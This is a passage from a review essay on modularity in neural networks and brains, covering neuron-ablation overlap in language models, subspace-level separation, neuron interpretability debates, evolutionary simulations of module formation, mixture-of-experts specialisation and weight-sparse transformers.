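| Neurons on each list | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Accuracy lost within domains | Accuracy lost across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
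| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

When the lists contain the top 5% of neurons, the overlap across domains is nearly as high as the overlap within them, and ablating one domain's neurons substantially harms the others. Longer lists overlap more by chance, but two random lists of 5% would overlap by only about 2.6%. Even the 3.0% overlap between short lists is about 60 times the overlap expected by chance. Random lists are a lenient comparison because some neurons may matter for almost everything, but strict separation would rule out such neurons.

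Attribution patching also misses any neuron whose activation is the same in both versions of a problem, such as "132 − 129" and "130 − 129". The neuron's score is zero, however much the calculation depends on it. The ablation test misses it too, because it replaces the activation with an equal one. Neurons that recognise a request for an answer, for instance, could contribute to all 46 tasks without appearing on any list. Comparing brain scans for sentences and nonwords similarly cancels out activity in the visual areas that process both.

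Hanna and colleagues did find some overlap between circuits. Every circuit included every MLP layer, and most of what the circuits shared was connections between MLP layers, throughout the model. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, so two circuits can share one without using the same neurons in it. Kisako and colleagues add that a few shared connections could be very important to several tasks, so low overlap wouldn't necessarily mean the tasks are independent.

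Looking only at single neurons can also make two abilities seem less separate than they are. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, describe networks in which two abilities share neurons but use separate subspaces.

### Separate abilities and the steps inside them

These results don't show how a model carries out any one ability, because Han and colleagues compared whole tasks. A set of neurons that matters only for arithmetic could implement the method taught in school, a table of memorised sums or a collection of rules of thumb, and ablating those neurons would give much the same results in each case.

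Kisako and colleagues came closer to testing a particular step. To calculate 6 + 2 × 5, a person first notices that the multiplication has to come before the addition. The researchers asked the models which part of such an expression to calculate first, without asking for the result. Four of the five models were almost always right. If the models also took this step when calculating, the circuit for calculation should have been able to identify which part comes first. But the circuits for calculating and for finding the first step couldn't reliably do each other's tasks.

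The models may therefore follow the order of operations without computing it as a separate step. But the failure is only moderate evidence for this, because a calculation circuit might represent the order and lack the connections needed to output it. An interchange intervention on the order itself would be a better test.

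## When single neurons are mixed but subspaces are separate

Han and colleagues measured how much two tasks overlap by counting the neurons that matter for both. But two tasks can depend on exactly the same neurons and still be separable if each uses a different combination of those neurons' activity.

### Two variables in two neurons

Suppose a network sees a cloud of coloured dots and has to answer two questions: are the dots moving right or left, and are they red or green? Let m be +1 for right and −1 for left, and let k be +1 for red and −1 for green. Everything the network knows about the dots is in two neurons, whose activity can go above or below a resting level of zero:

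neuron 1 = m + k

neuron 2 = m − k

Both neurons have mixed selectivity, since each responds to a combination of motion and colour. The rest of the network recovers motion, m, from half the sum of their responses and colour, k, from half the difference.

Silencing neuron 1 leaves only m − k. If m and k differ, the difference is +2 or −2, and the network still gets both answers right. If they are equal, it is 0 and the network has to guess. The table shows the resulting accuracy and the effect of removing a combination instead of a neuron. To remove the sum, for example, the experimenter subtracts the two neurons' average from each, which leaves k and −k.

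| What is removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Neuron 2 | 75% | 75% |
| The sum | 50% | 100% |
| The difference | 100% | 50% |

Lesioning a single neuron disrupts the processing of both motion and colour, which suggests that they depend on the same neurons. But rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two combinations of the neurons' activity, one that depends only on motion and one that depends only on colour. Removing either combination disrupts the processing of only that feature, which is a perfect double dissociation.

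This works because each neuron adds or subtracts the two variables. A neuron could instead hold their product, m × k, which is positive for red dots moving right and for green dots moving left. No rotation can recover motion or colour from this product, but it can be useful. If the network has to press a button only when m and k are equal, no weighted sum of m and k is enough to decide when to press, while m × k gives the answer directly.

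### Mixed responses in the cortex

Rigotti and colleagues (2013) found this second, nonlinear kind of mixing in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember a sequence of two pictures. After subtracting each neuron's average response to a variable, such as the type of memory test, they could still decode the variable from the whole population, because neurons responded to it in combination with other variables. The nonlinear part was weaker when the monkeys recalled the sequence wrongly, even though the pictures could still be decoded. This suggests that the mixing helps with the task, though the evidence is only a correlation.

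The dots in the example above come from an experiment by Mante and colleagues (2013), in which monkeys judged either the motion or the colour of moving dots, depending on a cue. Single prefrontal neurons responded to mixtures of motion, colour and cue, but motion and colour lay along separate directions in the population's activity.

Brain scans have also failed to reveal a separate region for syntax, the grammatical structure of a sentence, where linguists might expect one. Fedorenko and colleagues (2020) found no part of the language network that responded more to syntax than to the meanings of words. But the smallest volume a scan can measure contains a great many neurons, so two intermingled groups of neurons, or two subspaces of the same neurons, would look like a single shared process.

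In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience labs, published a more detailed brain-wide map based on recordings from individual neurons. The researchers recorded more than 600,000 neurons in 279 brain areas of 139 mice as the animals turned a wheel to move a striped pattern from the left or right of a screen to the centre. Information about the pattern appeared briefly and at first mainly in visual areas, while activity related to the coming movement was present almost everywhere. This evidence would make it hard to single out one decision-making area. But the map shows where a signal can be read, not where the mouse needs it, and signals that spread across the same areas could still occupy separate subspaces.

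### Recurrent networks that learn many tasks

Yang and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks on 20 tasks modelled on those that neuroscientists give to animals. They then measured how much each unit's activity varied from trial to trial in each task. For two tasks A and B, they computed

(variance in A − variance in B) / (variance in A + variance in B)

A unit with a variance of 9 in task A and 1 in task B scores 0.8. A score near +1 or −1 means the unit specialises in one task, and a score near 0 means it varies about equally in both.

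Whether units specialised depended on the activation function, the rule that converts a unit's total input into its activity. Networks with softplus, a smoothed version of the rectifier that never goes below zero, formed clusters of units that served particular tasks, and lesions of a cluster impaired those tasks. Networks with tanh, which squeezes any input into the range from −1 to 1, had no clear clusters. Saha and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained networks of 256 units on 11 of these tasks. They compared Anti, where the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, with DM1, where it must report which of two stimuli is stronger. On this comparison, 74% of units scored above 0.5 or below −0.5 with softplus but only 30% did with tanh, although both networks got more than 95% of trials right on every task.

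Driscoll and colleagues (2024) looked at how activity in such networks changes over time instead of which units are active. They found dynamical motifs, which are patterns of change that do a particular job and that several tasks share. For example, the network used the same ring of stable states for all tasks that require remembering a direction, with one position on the ring for each direction. Csordás and colleagues hardly ever found this kind of reuse. In Driscoll's study, all the tasks have the same inputs and outputs, so the network can share a motif between them without learning extra routing. When unit activity couldn't go below zero, each motif belonged to a cluster of units. Driscoll and colleagues suspected that tanh networks have similar parts that don't line up with individual units.

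### Three levels of modularity

Saha and colleagues tested that suspicion by searching for a map Q that rewrites a network's activity h in new coordinates:

z = Qh

One block of the new coordinates is for task A, another is for task B, and a third, the residual, holds everything else. Modularity has three levels, which differ in the kinds of map they allow.

At the strictest level, Q is a permutation, which only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of whole neurons. Training works by small adjustments, but two neurons can't be swapped gradually. The search therefore uses a matrix of fractions whose rows and columns each sum to 1, and rounds it to the nearest permutation at the end.

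At the next level, Q is a rotation, so the blocks are perpendicular subspaces, like the sum and the difference in the two-neuron example. The loosest level allows any invertible linear map, which can also stretch and shear the space. Suppose motion shifts a network's activity along one direction and colour shifts it along another, 45 degrees away. A shear can give each its own coordinate, but a rotation can't. A penalty limits the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest. Every permutation reorders the axes, and every rotation is an invertible map, so each level allows every separation that the stricter ones allow.

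For the recurrent networks, the researchers trained Q together with two linear readouts. One had to produce the correct outputs for task A using only the first block, and the other had to produce those for task B using only the second. They then tested the blocks by ablation. At every time step, they converted the network's activity into the new coordinates, set one block to zero, and converted the result back before the network continued.

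They summarise the result with a double dissociation index, which is the smaller of the two intended accuracy losses minus the larger of the two side effects, or zero if the difference is negative. The table shows averages for ten tanh networks that Saha and colleagues trained on Mante's dots task, using an invertible map.

| Subspace removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
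| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the side effects are 3.6 and 2.6 points, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. The separation is cleaner than the index suggests, because guessing gives 50% on a two-choice task and accuracy had only about 37 points to lose. Removing the residual hurt both tasks equally, so the networks also relied on something the two tasks share.

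For Anti and DM1, the index depended on both the activation function and the level.

| Kind of map | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Whole neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the first row, neurons are assigned to blocks by how much they vary in each task. Training a permutation to find a better assignment raised the tanh score only to 0.08. The two tasks separate at every level in softplus networks, while in tanh networks they share neurons but have at least partly separate subspaces, as Driscoll and colleagues suspected.

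Even a rotation can't always separate the variables. On the dots task, neurons and rotations both gave an index near zero, whether the blocks had 2 dimensions or 50, and only invertible maps separated motion from colour. In the same networks, a regression found one direction that tracked motion and another, almost perpendicular, that tracked colour. Each accounted for about 77% of the variation in its variable, but removing either one lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so a direction can track a variable without the network relying on it much.

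### Pictures and sentences

Saha and colleagues also applied their maps to trained vision and language models, but with a weaker test. In the vision models, they looked for separate subspaces for a picture's content and its style. They trained the map on photographs that a program had redrawn in the styles of different paintings. It learned to place versions of the same photograph close together in the content subspace and pictures in the same style close together in the style subspace.

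The test used 100 new photographs in 100 new styles. For each picture, the researchers found its nearest neighbours in each subspace and counted how many shared its style or content. In the vision transformer Swin-Base, the style subspace gave 16.1 times as many style matches as the content subspace when any invertible map was allowed. The ratio was 7.2 for rotations and 1.1 for permutations. For content matches, the corresponding ratios were 5.3, 2.6 and 1.0. The ResNets were an exception, with ratios below 1.3 even for invertible maps.

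For language models, one subspace had to group paraphrases and the other sentences with the same grammatical template. The score is 0 if both subspaces find the matching sentences equally well, and 1 if only the intended subspace finds them. In GPT-2 XL, permutations scored 0 for both syntax and meaning, while invertible maps scored 0.95 for syntax and 0.79 for meaning.

These retrieval tests show that a linear map can extract the two kinds of information separately, but not that the models use them separately. Showing that would take an ablation, such as removing the syntax subspace and checking whether the model starts to make agreement errors while still choosing words that make sense. Saha and colleagues describe behavioural tests of this sort as a natural next step.

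It is also uncertain what the language subspaces capture. Paraphrases often share words, so the meaning subspace may partly track vocabulary. By the researchers' count, the sentences with matching syntax share few words at the same positions, but the published examples reuse words such as "through", "their" and "when". A subspace that detected these small words could do well without representing grammatical structure.

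The researchers then used the subspaces to predict brain scans. The style subspace predicted early visual areas better than the content subspace did, and the reverse was true for higher visual areas. In the language areas, meaning predicted activity better than syntax did, and the model's complete representation predicted it best. This fits Fedorenko and colleagues' findings, but it doesn't establish that the brain keeps syntax and meaning in separate subspaces.

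### Whether the search creates the separation

A complex enough nonlinear map can make an untrained network appear to compute almost anything. Linear maps are much less powerful, but Saha and colleagues still had to show that the separation they found wasn't an artifact of their search.

Replacing the learned maps for the dots task with random maps that stretch the space by the same amounts lowered the average index from 0.261 to 0.0009. This is a weak check, since a random block is unlikely to line up with either task. Repeating the search after shuffling the correct answers is a stricter check, because it allows the same freedom to optimise but leaves no real structure to find. This gave an index of 0.010. For the vision models, shuffling the content and style labels also removed nearly all of the separation.

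The search also failed when the two functions overlapped by definition. On images of handwritten digits in different styles, it found no double dissociation between the content of each image and the digit it showed. Anything that identifies the exact image also identifies the digit. The search still separated content from style on the same images.

Some pairs of cognitive tasks didn't separate either. In DM1, the network compares two stimuli that appear together, and in a related task it compares two stimuli with a delay between them. The best index for this pair was 0.05 with softplus and zero with tanh. This result confirms that the search doesn't always find a separation, but we can learn little from it about whether the network has a separate part for memory, because a double dissociation can't reveal a step that one task adds to another.

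These controls make it unlikely that flexibility alone explains the results. Rotations still deserve more trust than other invertible maps, which can more easily create the parasite features that Sutter, Yao and colleagues warned about. The tanh index of 0.37 is therefore more reliable evidence than the 0.47, and the result for the dots task, which depends entirely on the more general maps, is less reliable than either. Even in the dots task, the networks must have some directions that affect one judgement and have little effect on the other.

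### Neurons with one main job

This work suggests looking past single neurons, but other researchers argued in late 2026 that neurons in language models are much easier to interpret than most of the field had assumed. Anthropic (2023), for example, had concluded that the neuron isn't a natural unit for people to understand. Researchers usually explained this by superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons.

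Cammarata now disputes this. In Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He thinks many apparent mixtures are extensions of a single concept. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters in sequence. Someone who saw only the neuron's final behavior might reasonably count more than one job. He acknowledges that his estimate depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations an investigator includes.

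A companion paper by his colleagues, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides more systematic tests on a different Qwen model. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range. They traced which other neurons drive each neuron and which ones use its output, and sorted these patterns into groups. Most neurons had either a single group or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Given only the description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

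*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study, measures what a neuron contributes instead of what activates it. Each neuron in an MLP layer adds a fixed vector to the model's activity, scaled by how active the neuron is. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron looks mixed when judged by its inputs, but its output is the same in both cases. In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The study also found that changing a model's answer to a factual question usually requires changing many neurons, so a neuron can be easy to interpret without being a complete module.

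Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons of this kind steered models about as well as trained methods did. At detecting harmful text, they were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword search.

Researchers also disagree about how many neurons a model needs at once. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model as the features of a sparse autoencoder, but a sparse description can still include many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token for their loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in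 the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The larger number makes it harder to follow a whole computation neuron by neuron, but it doesn't contradict the claim that each neuron has one job, which inneratom-ai had not yet tested.

Both sides can be right, partly because they study different units. For language models, Saha and colleagues averaged a layer's output over the words of a sentence. That output belongs to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. Cammarata and the Anthropic researchers studied neurons inside the MLP layers, where each neuron applies its own nonlinear function. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack many features into the residual stream, where space is scarcer, but not into MLP neurons, where interference would do too much harm. If Linsefors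 is right, the coordinates of a layer's output could be thoroughly mixed even when the neurons that write to it are not.

They also address different questions. A neuron can have one function and still serve several tasks. One that detects plural nouns, for example, could help a model choose between "is" and "are" and work out how many people a story is about. Cammarata would count it as a neuron with one function, while a search for separate neurons for syntax and meaning would find that both use it. Han and colleagues' ablations suggest that whole neurons are enough to separate language from formal reasoning fairly well. Nobody has yet shown the same for syntax and meaning. A direct test would be to apply Saha and colleagues' three kinds of map to MLP neurons, with ablation in place of retrieval.

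## Conditions under which modules form

Marr expected modules because they make a system easier to improve. But neither evolution nor training follows a plan, so this benefit doesn't explain how modules form. Researchers have proposed several causes, including the structure of the task and pressure to limit wiring, and have tested most of them in simulations, where they can change one condition at a time.

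Some of these simulations measure structure and others measure function. A network has structural modules if its neurons form groups with many connections inside them and few between them. It has functional modules if different groups do different jobs. A network can have structural modules without functional ones.

### Tasks that nearly come apart

Simon illustrated near-decomposability with the rooms and cubicles of a building. Suppose A1 and A2 are cubicles in one room, and B1 and B2 are cubicles in another. A small matrix describes how quickly their temperatures even out. Each entry is the fraction of the temperature difference between the row's cubicle and the column's cubicle that the row's cubicle makes up in an hour.

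| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A2 | 0.40 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 0.40 |
| B2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.40 | – |

If one part of room A starts 10 degrees warmer than another part, the difference falls below a tenth of a degree within three hours. If room A as a whole starts 10 degrees warmer than room B, the difference after three hours is still 8.8 degrees. A matrix can describe the same kind of structure in a task, with entries for how much each part of the answer depends on each part of the input. If the large entries form blocks, a system can work on each block almost separately. If all the entries are about equal, no division is better than any other.

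Simon used a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, to explain why complex things tend to have modules. Their watches have 1,000 parts each. When Tempus stops to answer the phone, the unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit and ten larger units into a watch, so Hora loses only the unit in progress when the phone rings.

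Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. The average number of attempts needed to add n parts in a row is

(0.99⁻ⁿ − 1) / 0.01

Tempus needs 1,000 in a row, which takes about 2.3 million attempts. Hora needs only ten in a row but has to do this 111 times per watch, which takes about 1,200 attempts. Tempus is therefore about 2,000 times slower. Simon's rougher calculation gave 4,000, though he didn't mean the number to be taken literally. He concluded that complex forms evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms.

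Simon's argument is about which parts hold together during construction, so Hora's units of ten needn't have separate jobs in telling the time. An introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper points out that real systems have connections that cut across the hierarchy, and that Simon could only hope these matter less.

A network can solve a task that has clear parts without having clear parts itself. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) simulated the evolution of networks on tasks with a hierarchical structure. The networks became hierarchical only when the simulation penalized connections.

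Whether modules form also depends on the kind of mutation. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compares mutations that multiply the strength of an interaction by a random number with mutations that add one. With the same modular goal, only multiplication led to modules. If an interaction has a strength of 0.01, multiplying it by anything between 0.5 and 1.5 leaves it tiny, so an unneeded connection stays close to zero. Adding a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 would usually make it much stronger. The researchers consider multiplication the better model of biological mutations.

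### Goals that change but share subproblems

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005) proposed that modules arise when goals keep changing but share subproblems. They evolved logic circuits, as well as networks with a simulated retina of eight pixels. The networks' goal alternated between reporting whether certain patterns, called objects, appeared on both the left and the right, and reporting whether an object appeared on either side. A network with a separate detector for each side can switch goals by changing only its last step, whereas a network without separate detectors may need changes throughout.

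*Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* summarises simulations of networks evolving toward a goal. With a constant goal, even a network that started out modular soon gained connections that improved its performance but blurred its modules. With alternating goals, networks evolved a module for each subproblem and rewired the connections between modules after each change. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later explained the effect with a model simple enough to solve mathematically. The model also suggests why changing goals can make evolution faster than a constant goal does.

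Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, measured how much modularity helps networks adapt to a new goal. They took networks that had mastered one retina goal and switched them to the other. When the goal changed from "both sides" to "either side", the more modular networks needed a median of 3 generations to adapt and the less modular ones needed 65. In the other direction, the medians were 12 and 222.5. The more modular networks had evolved under a penalty for connections that still applied after the switch, so modularity may not explain the whole difference.

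Changing goals don't always produce modules. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* simulated gene networks with alternating targets and found no increase in modularity under any combination of settings. The researchers suspected this was because the whole target changed each time. But modules also failed to evolve when only half of the relevant genes affected fitness.

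The evidence from living things is also disputed. The bacterial study found that species from more variable habitats tend to have more modular metabolic networks, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* questions the link. Clune and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many natural environments change in the required way, or whether they change often enough.

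Modules can also evolve when goals don't change. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* describes simulated gene networks that had to produce a new pattern of activity under some conditions while keeping an old pattern under others, as cells in different parts of a body do. Modules evolved because they stopped one pattern from interfering with the other.

### The cost of connections

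Nerve fibres take up space, use energy and delay signals. Clune and colleagues tested whether drawbacks like these could produce modules even if the goal never changed. They ran 50 trials in which selection favoured only accuracy on the "both sides" task, and 50 in which it also favoured shorter connections. In the second set, connection length counted only a quarter of the time. Each trial lasted 25,000 generations.

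The measure of structural modularity was Q, the share of connections that lie inside modules minus the share expected by chance. If 80% of connections lie inside modules and 50% would by chance, Q is 0.3.

| Result | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Structural modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Trials with a neuron that perfectly solves each side | 0% | 39% |
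| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |

The researchers then searched for the most accurate network at each combination of total connection length and modularity. Many non-modular networks solved the task perfectly, which explains why selection for accuracy alone didn't produce modules. But the perfect networks with the shortest total connection length were modular. The effect didn't depend on the layout of the retina, since Q still reached 0.35 when the researchers scrambled the positions of the inputs. Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results.

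The connection cost raised modularity even on a task without separable parts, reporting whether any four pixels were on. So high structural modularity doesn't show that a network has divided its task into subproblems. On the original task, 44% of the networks that evolved with the cost didn't separate left from right.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to networks that learn instead of evolving. According to Clune and colleagues, an earlier study found that shorter connections made learning networks more modular, but the result didn't hold with other learning rules. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) note that two later studies produced modular networks only when they combined the connection cost with another form of regularisation or optimisation.

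### Layout and energy in brains

Béna and Goodman cite evidence that the total length of the brain's wiring is close to the minimum. But brains also maintain long-range connections and densely connected hubs, so they must balance keeping wiring short against other demands.

Some of the brain's layout is in place before an animal has much experience. In the embryo, signalling molecules spread across the developing cortex, and their concentration at each point helps determine which area will form there. Nerve fibres then bring different kinds of information to different areas, so one area may come to specialise in vision partly because its signals come from the eyes.

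Some evolutionary psychologists give natural selection a more direct role. *Allocating structure to function* discusses their view, massive modularity, which holds that selection shaped separate mechanisms for tasks such as perceiving speech and choosing food. On this view, modules evolved because of what they do, whereas in Clune's simulations they were a by-product of reducing wiring.

Language and formal reasoning can come to depend on partly different neurons without any pressure to save energy or shorten connections. Han and colleagues found this specialisation in language models, and ordinary training doesn't penalise the energy a neuron uses or the distance between neurons. Such pressures may still matter in brains, because the same outcome can have different causes. Language models also face scarcity of another kind, because they have a fixed number of neurons.

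They also don't explain how the brain is laid out. The order of neurons within a layer of a language model is arbitrary, so specialised neurons don't have to be near one another. In the brain, neurons with related functions often lie close together, as we would expect if short wiring and developmental gradients help to arrange them.

### Compartments without separate functions

*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) tested whether building a network in compartments and limiting the connections between them makes the compartments specialise. The network had two groups of 100 neurons, with all possible connections within each group. Each group received its own handwritten digit as input. The network had to output the first digit if both were odd or both were even, and the second otherwise.

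Each group could identify its own digit and tell the other group only whether that digit was odd or even, so one bit of information was enough. The researchers varied the fraction p of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction between the groups. For this design,

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

The highest possible value is 0.5. With 1,000 connections in each direction, Q is 0.41, and with 100 it is 0.49.

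The researchers measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a small readout to name each digit from a group's activity, used masks to see which group's weights mattered for each digit, and checked whether a group's activity stayed the same when only the other group's digit changed. On the first and third measures, specialisation began to rise only when there were fewer than about 100 connections in each direction between the groups. On the second, it rose gradually at first and substantially only when Q passed about 0.4. Networks with a Q of 0.35 look fairly modular but showed little or no specialisation.

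Their 2025 experiments help explain when compartments specialise. The two digits had to vary independently. If they were usually the same, recognising one revealed a lot about the other, and the groups did not specialise. Limited resources also encouraged specialisation. When both groups saw both digits, they specialised mainly if each was too small to recognise two digits by itself. When each saw only its own digit, the number of connections between them mattered most.

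Specialisation could even change within a single trial. In heavily connected networks, it dropped as soon as the groups began to exchange signals. When the images were noisy, it kept falling, probably because each moment brought useful new information to share.

These networks are very small and their task is simple, and Q may not be the best measure of structure, but the results suggest that clusters in a map of the brain's wiring are weak evidence of separate functions. Other design choices also matter. For example, the activation function affected whether whole neurons specialised in Saha and colleagues' networks. As Csordás and colleagues found with addition, a network doesn't necessarily reuse a compartment that has its own function.

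### Experts in language models

Many large language models have modules built in by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, the MLP layers consist of many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Engineers use this design mainly to save computation, though the name "expert" suggests that each network covers a subject such as biology or law.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) found that most experts have narrower roles than subject specialists. They had a language model describe hundreds of experts from the texts on which each contributed most. One expert closed brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Another completed chemical names ending in "-amine" or "-ium", and a third dealt with the names of Iranian provinces and counties. A few did resemble subject specialists, such as one for patents and legal documents. Given only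 an expert's description, a second model could usually recognise texts on which that expert was active.

The researchers then tested 30 experts on new sentences written to match their descriptions. One sentence was "We need to address the elephant in the room", in which the expert should favour "room" after the second "the". In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that did most to promote the right word. On sentences written for other experts, 80% of the time the router didn't select it. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture what experts contribute, but only removing an expert would show whether the model depends on it.

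Herbst and colleagues also measured how much the words an expert promotes differ from its layer's average. The difference was much larger when they sorted the vocabulary into 5,000 narrow groups than into 10 broad ones, and they took this as further evidence that experts have narrow roles. But finer groups tend to make any two sets of words look more different, so the descriptions are better evidence than this measurement.

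The degree of compartmentalisation also seems to matter. Single neurons in experts were better at detecting particular concepts than neurons in ordinary MLP layers, and the advantage was greater in models that used a smaller share of their experts at a time. Neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%, were noticeably better at this than those in Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25%. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of routing.

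Experts can also specialise by language. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) found that 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen model favoured either Hebrew or English, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model. The threshold for favouring a language was low, a relative difference of 0.1 in how strongly the router used an expert for the two languages. A single expert doesn't always correspond to a single function. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports neurons that specialise in one domain inside experts that serve several.

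### Supplying the intermediate answer

Neural networks usually get feedback during training only on whether their final answer is right. Gülçehre and Bengio (2016), in *Knowledge Matters*, designed a task that most of the methods they tried could not learn from this feedback alone. Each image contained three simple shapes, which could be rotated or enlarged, and the network had to determine whether all three were the same.

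A person would identify the shapes and then compare them. The network had the same two stages. The first applied one small network to each of 64 patches of the image, and the second combined the results. In one version, the first stage was trained separately to name the shape in each patch, or to report that the patch was empty. In the other, both stages were trained together on the final answer. The table shows the error on new images, where guessing would give 50%.

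| Training images | With shape labels | Without shape labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30.7% | 48.6% |
| 40,000 | 3.1% | 36.0% |
| 80,000 | 0.01% | 12.4% |

A larger version without labels reached 6.7% on 80,000 images. Most general-purpose methods, including a standard convolutional network, stayed close to 50%.

The final answer gives little guidance because recognising shapes improves the network's answers only when it can recognise nearly all of them. A network that can identify one of the three shapes in an image still can't determine whether they all match. Training works by small improvements, but the first steps towards this solution may not improve the network's answers.

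The experiment shows that identifying the shapes is a useful step, since a network given that step learns the task quickly. It doesn't show that ordinary training finds the step, because the researchers supplied it. We can't tell from its error rate whether the network that reached 12.4% learned to identify shapes imperfectly or compared them some other way.

Despite these failures, a network can learn the task without labels for the intermediate step. In *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, Ramapuram and Webb (2018) solved it with a small general-purpose network and no shape labels. The network reached 100% accuracy with 486,000 training images and had an error of about 1% with 80,000. Its training differed from the failed attempts mainly in using better ways to set the initial weights, adjust them and keep activations in a suitable range. Whether a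 step is learnable can therefore depend on the training method. But the network's accuracy doesn't show whether it identified the shapes. Determining that would take an interchange intervention or a similar test.

Ramapuram and Webb then made a harder task, in which a network had to decide whether eight symbols of up to four types could be sorted into matching pairs. The image classifier ResNet-34 averaged 78.8% accuracy, while a new design called TypeNet reached 100% without any labels for the symbols. TypeNet adds up the evidence for each of several learned types across the whole image, which makes it easier to learn a useful intermediate representation, something like a count of each symbol.

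### Language models with mostly zero weights

Clune's simulations penalized networks for connections, whereas Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, strictly limited the number of connections. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

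The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers used a learned mask to find the smallest circuit that could still do the task when everything else in the model was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely impaired performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

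One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has nine connections and works in two steps, much like those a programmer might write. In the first layer, one neuron detects any quotation mark and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string.

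Another circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens would give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens only 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly. Both the complete model and dense models of similar ability made this mistake. This result supports their explanation, though they had picked the circuits they studied in detail for their apparent simplicity.

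Small circuits aren't necessarily separate modules. The main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses only nine of them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models have an understandable role, far more than in dense models, but notes that one weight can take part in many circuits.

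Sparsity also makes models less capable. For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Sparse models are also so inefficient to train and run that the researchers doubt they will ever match the best dense models.

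Researchers have begun to train sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned maps that translate each model's activations into the other's. Early results are promising, but a sparse model might reproduce a dense model's activations by a different calculation, as a transcoder can.
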